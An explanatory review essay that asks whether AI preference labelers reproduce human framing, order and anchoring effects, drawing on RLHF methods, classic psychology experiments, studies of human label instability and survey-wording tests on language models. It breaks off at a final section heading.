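# Do AI preference labelers reproduce human framing, order and anchoring effects?

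## How preference labels are made and what it means to construct a preference

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one response is better than another, or a rating from which such a judgment follows. Developers of language models collect large numbers of these labels to train models toward answers that people like and to compare finished models. People supplied the labels at first, but language models now supply many of them. A model that does this is called an AI preference labeler, or a large language model (LLM) judge when its labels are used for evaluation.

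Psychologists have known since around 1970 that a person's stated preference can change with the wording of the question, the order of the options, or a number the person happened to see beforehand. Whether model-made labels change in the same way is an empirical question, and it matters for training because the next model learns whatever patterns the labels contain.

### From two responses to a score

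To make a preference label, a developer has a model write two responses to a prompt and shows both to a labeler, who marks the better one. The method is most useful where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert uses the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can determine which poem is better, so a labeler has to judge them.

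Labelers record their judgments in different forms. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from one response to the other with no midpoint, so labelers had to favor one. Other interfaces allow a tie or collect only a thumbs up or down. Labelers can also rate each response alone, for example from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

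From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives any single response a score. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data set as probable as possible under the formula, which raises the scores of responses that labelers often choose and lowers the scores of those they often reject. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then trains the language model itself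 to produce high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model of the labeler behind the formula. In this model, each option has a fixed value for the labeler, who perceives it with some random error and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Some versions add a coefficient for how reliable the labeler is, and lower values bring the answers closer to coin flips. The model therefore allows for mistakes, provided they are random.

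### Putting a model in the labeler's place

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. They had an assistant write two responses to each of a set of harmful prompts, then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which response was better according to a written principle. They used on the order of ten principles in all. They then trained a single reward model on these labels and the helpfulness labels, which people still supplied.

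Two years later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI labelers directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their prompt to the labeling model contained an introduction, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending that asked for the answer "1" or "2". They used the probabilities the model gave the two digits as a soft label, for example 0.6 against 0.4. Because the model's answer could depend on which candidate came first, they asked twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to an untreated baseline 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the model trained on human labels, a difference within statistical error. The model trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88 percent of the time, against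 76 percent for the one trained on human labels.

Lambert writes in *Lecture 7* of the same course that AI feedback became the default after some early debate. Cost is clearly part of the reason. He estimates that one human preference costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's written constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The leading laboratories still value human preference data, however.

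Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels reduces random error but not systematic bias, which the reward model learns as if it were part of what people want.

### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula contains two scores, which depend on the prompt and the responses. It has no term for the wording of the instruction, the order of the responses, or whether the labeler had to choose or rate. A developer who applies it therefore assumes that none of these systematically affects the labeler's answer.

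Economists have long made the same assumption about choice in general. Slovic's review of three decades of experiments, *The Construction of Preference*, divides it into two requirements. Description invariance requires that a preference stay the same when the same options are described differently. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same when the method of asking changes. Without both, one cannot represent a person's preferences as maximizing value on a single scale, which is what a reward model provides.

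People violate both requirements. The experiments below are the standard demonstrations, and researchers have since put versions of several of them to language models.

**Choosing versus pricing.** In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2. Their average payoffs were nearly equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest selling price they would accept for each.

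The 173 students chose the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If carelessness were the cause, the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, would have been common too, but 144 students never made it. Lichtenstein and Slovic later tested 14 people individually, with real money, long instructions and three rounds of each question. By the proportions in their results, these people still priced the long shot higher in 56 percent of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet, and made the opposite reversal in 11 percent. One student chose the safe bet all three times and priced the long shot higher all three times. In an interview after the experiment, he said he was satisfied with his choices and his prices.

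Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so a person who has to name one starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually too little. A person who chooses has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. Slovic reports later evidence that fits this explanation, in which reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when experimenters replaced the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass. He also reports that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and controlled for thirteen possible flaws, but still got the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A labeler working through a queue of comparisons is probably closer to the students than to those traders. Comparing responses and rating them from 1 to 5 are also different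 procedures, as choosing and pricing are, so they may not rank responses the same way.

**Framing.** A framing effect is a change in answer caused by describing the same options in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program. A second group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the first program.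 Tversky and Kahneman attributed the shift to a general pattern in which people avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

If these percentages were treated as labels, the Bradley-Terry formula would score the certain program 0.94 higher than the gamble at 72 percent and 1.27 lower at 22 percent. A data set with equal numbers of both versions would give 47 percent and a gap close to zero. A developer would conclude that people hardly care which program is chosen, although each group had a clear preference.

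An **order effect** is a change in answer caused by the sequence of questions or options. A labeler who reads two long responses in turn may favor the first because it set the standard (a primacy effect) or the second because it is fresher in memory (a recency effect). Since either can occur, an order effect has no default direction. Between two compared responses, it is usually called position bias. Kaufmann and colleagues describe similar effects within a single option, such as a video clip whose opening and end may count for more than its middle. They also note that the order of a whole series of questions can matter because labelers get better at the task, get tired, and may develop their preferences as they go, with earlier examples influencing how they judge later ones. Researchers can detect an order effect by swapping the order and asking again, preferably with other people who have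 not seen the pair.

An **anchoring effect** occurs when a number or verdict shown beforehand pulls a judgment toward it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wines and chocolates. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The offers were real, since a random draw decided whether one of the answers would lead to a sale. Students whose last two digits were in the lowest fifth were willing to pay $16 on average for the keyboard, while those in the highest fifth were willing to pay $56.

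The threefold difference came from only 55 students, and it is better read as a demonstration that anchoring of values happens than as an estimate of its usual size. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, has since re-examined this manipulation. Ariely and colleagues also found anchoring when participants had just experienced what they were asked to value. They played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and then asked what payment they would want to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents.

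In the product experiment, however, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their anchor number. The anchor changed the amounts they gave but barely affected how they ranked similar products. This gives some reason to expect anchors to affect comparisons less than ratings, at least when the anchor bears equally on both options. The same reasoning does not cover a remark that one particular response is better.

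### Preferences made while answering

People's preferences can come out differently depending on the question. Slovic argues that the experiments best fit the view that people often build a preference in the course of answering. He opens his review with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used for the same purpose. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire represents the view Slovic favors. On the first umpire's view, which is also the Bradley-Terry view, a preference is like body temperature: it already exists and can be measured with some error. On the second's, people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table.

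A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question draws attention to. A construction effect is a systematic change in the stated preference caused by how someone asks for it, with the options unchanged. The four demonstrations above are all construction effects. Simon et al. (2008) found that changes in preference that arose while people were making up their minds had disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand without committing themselves to them in later decisions.

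The claim is that labelers often construct their preferences, not that they always do. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that the standard picture works tolerably well when labelers share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold a stable view, and use an interface that does not distort it. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. Problems are more likely with unfamiliar or value-laden material, such as whether an answer about abortion is neutral, and instability has been found in real human labeling data. A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues write that if a labeler picks response A in three contexts out of four, that is a weak preference and training on it is defensible. They worry about variation that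 depends on surface wording or presentation order, which a reward model should not learn.

Construction effects on preferences also differ from the same effects on factual estimates, although the experiments look alike. In a 1974 study that Ariely and colleagues recount, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result. People then gave higher estimates when the wheel had landed on a higher number. That question has a correct answer, so a shift away from it is an error. The keyboard has no correct personal value to compare with the $16 or the $56, so an experiment can show that an irrelevant number changed the answer without showing which answer was distorted.

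Preference labels often mix judgments of fact with judgments of taste. A labeler who compares two explanations of the French Revolution judges whether the dates are correct, but also which tone and length are better. If a hint changes an AI labeler's verdict by making it misjudge a date, the label is worse by any standard. If the hint changes its verdict on tone, whether the label is worse depends on what people want a label to be, and they disagree about that.

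### Measuring a model against people

To compare a model with people, an experimenter asks both groups two versions of a question that differ only in the feature being tested. Each group's effect is the difference between its answers to the two versions, for example in the percentage who choose option A. The effect ratio is the model's effect divided by the human effect on the same material.

Suppose 60 percent of people choose option A under the first wording and 50 percent under the second, a shift of 10 points. Four models answer the same question in both wordings.

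| Shift in the model | Effect ratio | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | reproduced |
| 0 points | 0 | erased |
| 40 points | 4 | amplified |
| −5 points | −0.5 | reversed |

Real results fall between these, and a ratio of 0.6 is best reported as 0.6 rather than assigned to either case. A ratio of zero also needs checking, because a model that chooses option A 99 percent of the time under both wordings shows no shift but may have had no room to shift.

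The ratio is undefined when people show no effect and unreliable when they show almost none. If people shift by half a point and a model by 20, the ratio is 40, but if sampling error had put the human shift at minus half a point, it would be minus 40, even though the model's behavior was the same. A shift in a model where people show little or none therefore needs its own category, the model-only effect, with its size given in points. Model-only effects could also go unnoticed. Decades of research on people would lead a developer to look for an amplified effect, but the developer might have no reason to test whether, say, a model is sensitive to the options being labeled with letters or digits.

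Developers more often report a simpler figure, the share of pairs on which the model and people agree. Lee and colleagues call theirs AI labeler alignment. They convert the model's soft label for each pair into a binary choice, score it 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it does not, and average the scores. This is a sensible measure of whether a model can replace human labelers overall, but it gives no information about the effect ratio. An effect is a difference in answers between two versions of a question, and the human labels in such a data set normally come from only one version.

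Even with labels under both versions, a model that ignores the wording can agree with people more often than one that reproduces the wording's effect on them. Suppose that, across 100 pairs of responses, people prefer response A in 60 under the first wording and in 50 under the second, because they switch from A to B on ten pairs. One model switches on the same ten pairs, but disagrees with people about ten others under both wordings, five in each direction. Its shift is 10 points, the ratio of its shift to the human shift is 1, and its agreement with people is 90 percent. A second model always answers as people do under the first wording, so its ratio is zero. It agrees with people on all 100 pairs under the first wording and on 90 under the second, an average of 95 percent.

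Common ways of computing agreement can also hide framing and order effects. When soft labels are turned into verdicts, a change of wording can move a model from 0.9 to 0.6 in favor of the same response without changing the agreement score. Lee and colleagues have good reason to average over both orders, but this removes much of the position bias from the labels and with it the evidence of how large the bias was. For summaries, they also kept only the pairs on which the human labelers were highly confident. Preferences on those pairs are presumably the least open to construction, so a model could match people very well there and still differ from them on close calls.

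## How stable human preference labels are

An AI labeler can reproduce a framing or order effect only if people show that effect on the same task. The classic experiments used gambles, prices and imaginary diseases, so they do not establish how large the effects are when people rate chatbot responses. There is little direct evidence on this because developers rarely have the same person rate the same response twice. Researchers have mostly had to search for accidental repeats in data collected for other purposes.

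### One person, one response, two ratings

The largest search used data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people in 75 countries gave 68,371 ratings of chatbot responses. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any topic and others on their values or on controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ratings. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn, which the participant also rated.

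Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of ratings in which one person rated nearly the same thing twice. They call a pair inconsistent if its two scores differ by at least 15 points, and 136 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent.

They also report that the typical participant gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20 percent. An appendix covers a much larger set of 43,933 similar pairs and counts 55 percent as inconsistent. That set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, since participants rated several responses to every prompt they wrote. Scoring a good response above a bad one is not inconsistent, so the 20 percent figure is safer.

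Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. Scores within these pairs differed by 35 points on average, and by 90 in one case. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by hand into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference and answers because the task demands it | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points |
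| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot, and more than one standard is reasonable | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the issue but has not reached a firm view | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points |

One participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant gave that reply ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude because they can think of no preference that would produce such scores. Another participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and they class these scores as constructed. A reader could reasonably find that answer balanced or evasive.

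These percentages describe 44 cases chosen because they were inconsistent, so the 57 percent figure for non-attitudes and the other percentages do not apply to human labels in general.

The sorting also depends heavily on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues coded, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and when they could not imagine one, they usually chose "non-attitude". They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that category, largely because of this coding rule. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

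The 44 also probably include few repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues describe no planned repeats, but their interface showed two responses from the same model at each turn after the first, and a model sometimes generates the same text twice. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation. One participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply about investing. Few people would have that exchange twice, word for word, so this participant more likely saw two identical replies side by side and thought the task was to tell them apart. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

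The repeats show that people sometimes give identical text very different scores, but not how often they change their minds. Other evidence suggests that the ratings contain a good deal of stable information. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to talk with four models and judge them, and also had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. The simulations predicted individual judgments far less well than a baseline set by the participants' own consistency. If the human judgments had been mostly noise, that baseline would have been too low for the simulations to fall far below it.

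### Two wordings of the same request

To study wording effects, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people all rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take 64 percent from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Participants rated requests, not responses, so their ratings are only indirectly comparable to preference labels.

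Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, but the set contained seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be the same request in different words. For these three pairs, 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
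|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's boron controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. One version is a request for steps to increase reactivity quickly while "ignoring alarms". The other is a request for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which some people may have read as an engineering goal. If so, part of the 15-point gap is a response to content. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with two reworded pairs and only 15 participants. The average rating moved by 17.7 points, but the shift was statistically significant for just one pair.

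### Random inconsistency and systematic shifts

Ratings of the app and reactor requests changed in different ways, and the difference matters a great deal for training. About the same share of people changed their rating by more than 30 points on each request. On the app request, some raised their rating and others lowered it, and the average hardly moved. On the reactor request, most lowered theirs, and the average fell by 15 points.

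A rating can be written as a sum of three parts:

rating = the person's view + shift + random error

The shift is, on average, the same for everyone who sees a given version of the question. The random error varies from rating to rating and is as likely to be positive as negative, so the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 5 ratings will typically be off by about 9 points, and the average of 100 ratings by about 2. But if a wording lowers ratings by 15 points, the average of 10,000 ratings will still be 15 points too low.

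A reward model does something similar to averaging when it learns from many labels on similar responses, so it can tolerate a lot of random inconsistency. Suppose 80 percent of attentive labelers prefer response A, but one label in five is chosen at random. The share for A falls to 74 percent, and the score gap under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A higher but underestimates the strength of the preference. Errors also stop cancelling out near the ends of a rating scale. On a harm scale, for example, a careless rating of a harmless prompt can only be too high.

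Developers can average out some systematic shifts in labels by varying what causes them. In *PRISM-X*, for example, Kirk and colleagues randomized where each model appeared on the screen, so that a tendency to favor one position would not benefit any one model. Developers can only do this for causes they have thought of.

The distinction also determines what a model can reproduce. An effect ratio for the reactor request would divide by a human shift of 14.9 points. The human shift for the app request is 1.1 points, which is too small to divide by, even though a fifth of the participants changed their ratings a great deal.

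### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human inconsistency does not cancel out, because inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. They found that filtering out these annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts in PluriHarms.

The researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variation in a person's ratings within a theme by the variation in the same person's ratings of random sets of prompts. The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

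The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, which Li and colleagues designed to range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 gets a high ratio for telling them apart, while one who rates every privacy question 70 gets a low ratio. The ratio may therefore reflect how much annotators judge by topic as well as how unstable their ratings are.

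The 18.6 percent figure also seems to combine two comparisons. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11.3 percent, and only the combined 28 would come close to the published figure. Many of the prompts were borderline, so using a random half of the annotators would presumably have changed some verdicts too. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

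Annotators who spread their ratings differently also differ in severity, so a rule for excluding annotators can change how harmful the content appears in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### The order of items and the layout of the screen

Labelers usually work through long queues, and their standards may drift as they go. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, tested this with 908 people in the United States who labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They grouped 3,000 tweets into random batches of 50. Fifteen people labeled each batch, three under each of five screen layouts, which produced 44,550 annotations.

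From the first tweet in a batch to the fiftieth, the estimated chance of a hate speech label fell by 2.8 percentage points and the chance of an offensive language label fell by 4.5. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as a possible cause but could not test this.

All fifteen people saw the tweets in a given batch in the same order, so each position contained only 60 different tweets. The tweets in later positions may have been slightly milder by chance. Having fifteen labels for each tweet does not help rule this out, so the result is less certain than one might expect from 44,550 annotations.

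The layout made a larger difference, and this comparison is cleaner because every layout covered the same tweets. The estimated rate of hate speech labels at the start of a batch was 28 percent when both questions were on one screen, and 35 percent when people went through the whole batch for offensive language and then again for hate speech. A developer who chose between these layouts for convenience could therefore change how many tweets were labeled as hate speech.

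Like an anchor that bears equally on both options, gradual drift probably does less harm to comparisons than to separate ratings.

### Changing what labelers see, learn and answer

In all of these studies the labelers' real views are unknown. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching all participants the same values. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a van loses a point for each move and gains a point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then saw pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

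There are at least two sensible ways to judge a path. One is by the points it has earned so far. Another is by its regret, which is the best final score possible at the start of the path minus the best still possible at its end. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may do well on points but badly on regret.

The researchers tried to get people to base their preferences on either points or regret. In one experiment, they displayed one of these measures next to each path without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the measures and gave them practice with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for points) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

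| What changed | Standard it was meant to favor | Labels matching that standard, control group | Labels matching it, changed version | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on screen | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | about 40 |
| Information on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | about 40 |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 10 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 10 |
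| Question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | 9 |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | 9 |

The effect of displayed information is the most convincing, because the groups were larger and nobody had to use the numbers they were shown. The trained groups also got a new question that named the quantity they had learned, such as which path had the highest score so far, so some of the training effect may come from people following instructions. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on one game and had them label another, training on points still worked (60 percent rose to 86), but training on regret did not.

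Changing the question had weaker results. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with the points standard by 10 points, while asking about decision-making had no effect, perhaps because people already leaned toward regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two reworded questions significantly increased agreement with the standard it was meant to favor. The groups were very small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for the main question experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension or attention test.

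Asking which path has better immediate outcomes is different from asking which path someone prefers, so a person may answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. The problem arises when a reward model is trained on both sets of answers as if they were about the same thing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as an opportunity for developers. If an algorithm assumes that people judge by regret, encouraging them to do so can improve its results. In most of their conditions, reward functions learned from the influenced labels led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's.

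### Which labels are most exposed

Labels are easiest to sway when the two responses are close in quality, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose some feature of the interface adds 0.5 to the score difference in favor of response A. If the two responses were equally good, the share of labelers choosing A rises from 50 to 62 percent. If A was already ahead by 3, the share rises from 95 to 97 percent. The increase in percentage points is six times as large for the close call, which is also the only case where it can change which response wins.

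The data fit this reasonably well. Very few people changed their ratings much on the harmless question about Goldman Sachs, but far more did on the app and reactor requests. Li and colleagues also found that people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range, although people can disagree without any of them being unsure. Two identical responses are the hardest pair to choose between, and such pairs may account for many of the widest gaps in PRISM.

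The case that labels on value-laden items are unstable rests more on reasoning than on data. Only 4 of the 44 inconsistencies in PRISM concerned value-laden content, while 18 concerned small talk, but small talk is much more likely to recur word for word, so these counts do not show which kind of content gets less stable labels. The better argument is that value-laden items often allow several defensible standards, and a small change in the question can determine which one a labeler applies. This effect should be strongest where people have no settled view, so someone with firm opinions about abortion may judge an answer on that subject more consistently than they judge two friendly greetings.

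Labels that compare a plainly good response with a plainly bad one are probably the most reliable, though people make mistakes on these too. One PRISM participant gave 91 out of 100 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. But such mistakes are mostly careless, and collecting more labels reduces their influence.

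## Survey wording experiments with models as respondents

There is little direct evidence on how wording and order affect people's preference labels, but survey researchers have studied for decades how they affect answers to opinion questions. Other researchers have since put such questions to language models to see whether their answers shift in the same way. Like labeling tasks, opinion questions have fixed options, no answer key, and respondents who may never have thought about the matter before.

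### How the experiments work

The experimenter writes two versions of a survey question that differ in one way that usually shifts people's answers. For example, one version lists the answers from "very important" to "not important", and the other reverses the order. The experimenter gives the model each version many times, because a model normally samples its answer from a probability distribution and can answer the same prompt differently. The experimenter then compares the direction and size of the model's shift with the shift in people.

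*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) takes several such changes from the survey literature. The table also includes acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| Asking for agreement with a statement | More agreement than the content explains (acquiescence) |
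| Reversing the order of the answers | Early answers gain in written surveys, late answers gain in spoken ones |
| Removing "don't know" | More answers near the middle of the scale (opinion floating) |
| Adding a middle answer | Many people choose it (central tendency) |
| Adding a typing error | None |

The typing error is a control. If a model's answers shift as much after a misspelling as after a reversal of the options, the shift after the reversal is poor evidence that the model reacts to order as people do, because it may react to any change in the text. Rupprecht and colleagues also use paraphrases as controls, but these are less reliable because a paraphrase can change what people think a question is about, as the two versions of the reactor request showed.

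### Early results and the effect of human feedback

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues published one of the first large tests in 2024. They gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions covering five human response biases and three control changes. The models included several from Meta's Llama 2 family and commercial models from OpenAI, all now several generations old.

Every model differed clearly from people in some way. Some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people's, and some shifted after changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. The most important comparison for labeling is between models with and without training on human feedback. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), this training made models less sensitive to changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to changes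 that don't.

Developers normally use models with this kind of training as labelers. If the pattern still holds, these labelers would reproduce only part of the human effects and add effects that humans don't show. Training may cause this by making models more certain of their answers, which leaves less room for the answers to shift. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because greater certainty should also have made the answers less sensitive to typing errors.

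Later work on acquiescence also found differences between models and people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned classification tasks on legal texts into questions such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". The questions were in English, German and Polish, with 37,975 variations in all. In English, the models leaned toward "no", while people lean toward "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence* also reports tests of newer models, some of which leaned strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

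These results show that a developer cannot predict even the direction of a particular model's bias from the human bias alone. They do not give an effect ratio, because Braun's legal questions differ from the opinion questions researchers usually use to measure acquiescence in people.

### The order of the answer options

Rupprecht and colleagues took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave nine models each question in its original form and in eleven altered versions, asking each version 25 times. This produced 18,600 answers per model and 167,400 in total. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a larger version of the study with 18 models and 334,800 interviews, where each interview is one answer to one question.

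The researchers expected models to favor answers listed first (primacy), but all nine favored those listed last (recency). In the larger version, almost all of the 18 models did too. The biggest change was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. This ratio alone doesn't show the change in percentage points, since a rise from 1 to 20 percent and a rise from 4 to 80 percent are both twentyfold.

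Whether recency counts as human-like depends on whether the comparison is with written or spoken surveys. People tend to favor the beginning of a list when they read it, perhaps because they stop at the first answer that seems good enough, and the end when they hear it read aloud. Rupprecht and colleagues point to the resemblance with spoken surveys. But written surveys are the more relevant comparison for labeling, because a model receives text and the human labelers it replaces read from a screen. Recency is the opposite of the effect people tend to show in written surveys.

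The test also changed the answers' positions and numbers together. In Rupprecht and colleagues' example, "very important" is answer 1 in the original list and answer 5 in the reversed one. The models replied with only the number, so a model that favored the number 5 would have looked as if it favored the last position.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues also found a recency effect in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). Reversing the answer scales moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all their models, which is about 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. They describe the corresponding effects in people as generally modest, which suggests that the models amplify them, but they did not test people on the same questions in both orders.

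In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), however, Google's Gemma 4 model showed primacy rather than recency in all ten versions of an experiment, and the effect was at least five times as large in some versions as in others. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the effect for each model, and its size with one prompt may be a poor guide to its size with another.

Order can also affect models where it does not affect people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* contains an example, from an experiment that researchers had run on people in 2019. The material mentioned a man and a woman, and the experimenters varied which came first.

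| Respondents | Share of variation due to order | Share due to order having different effects for different professions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 37.7% |

Neither effect was statistically significant in people, while all four were in the models, so *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) provides a fairly clear case of an effect that appears only in models. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat if the models' answers varied less than people's for other reasons. Each figure compares the variation due to order with the unexplained variation, so the same shift in points produces a larger figure when answers are otherwise more uniform.

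Rupprecht and colleagues found milder effects when they changed the middle of the scale. When they removed "don't know", the larger models' answers hardly changed, while those of some smaller models drifted weakly toward the center. When they added a middle option, the larger models' answers moved toward the center, as people's do, and the smaller models' answers were inconsistent. A model can thus show one human bias but not another, which a single score for human-likeness would hide.

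### The right pattern with the wrong size

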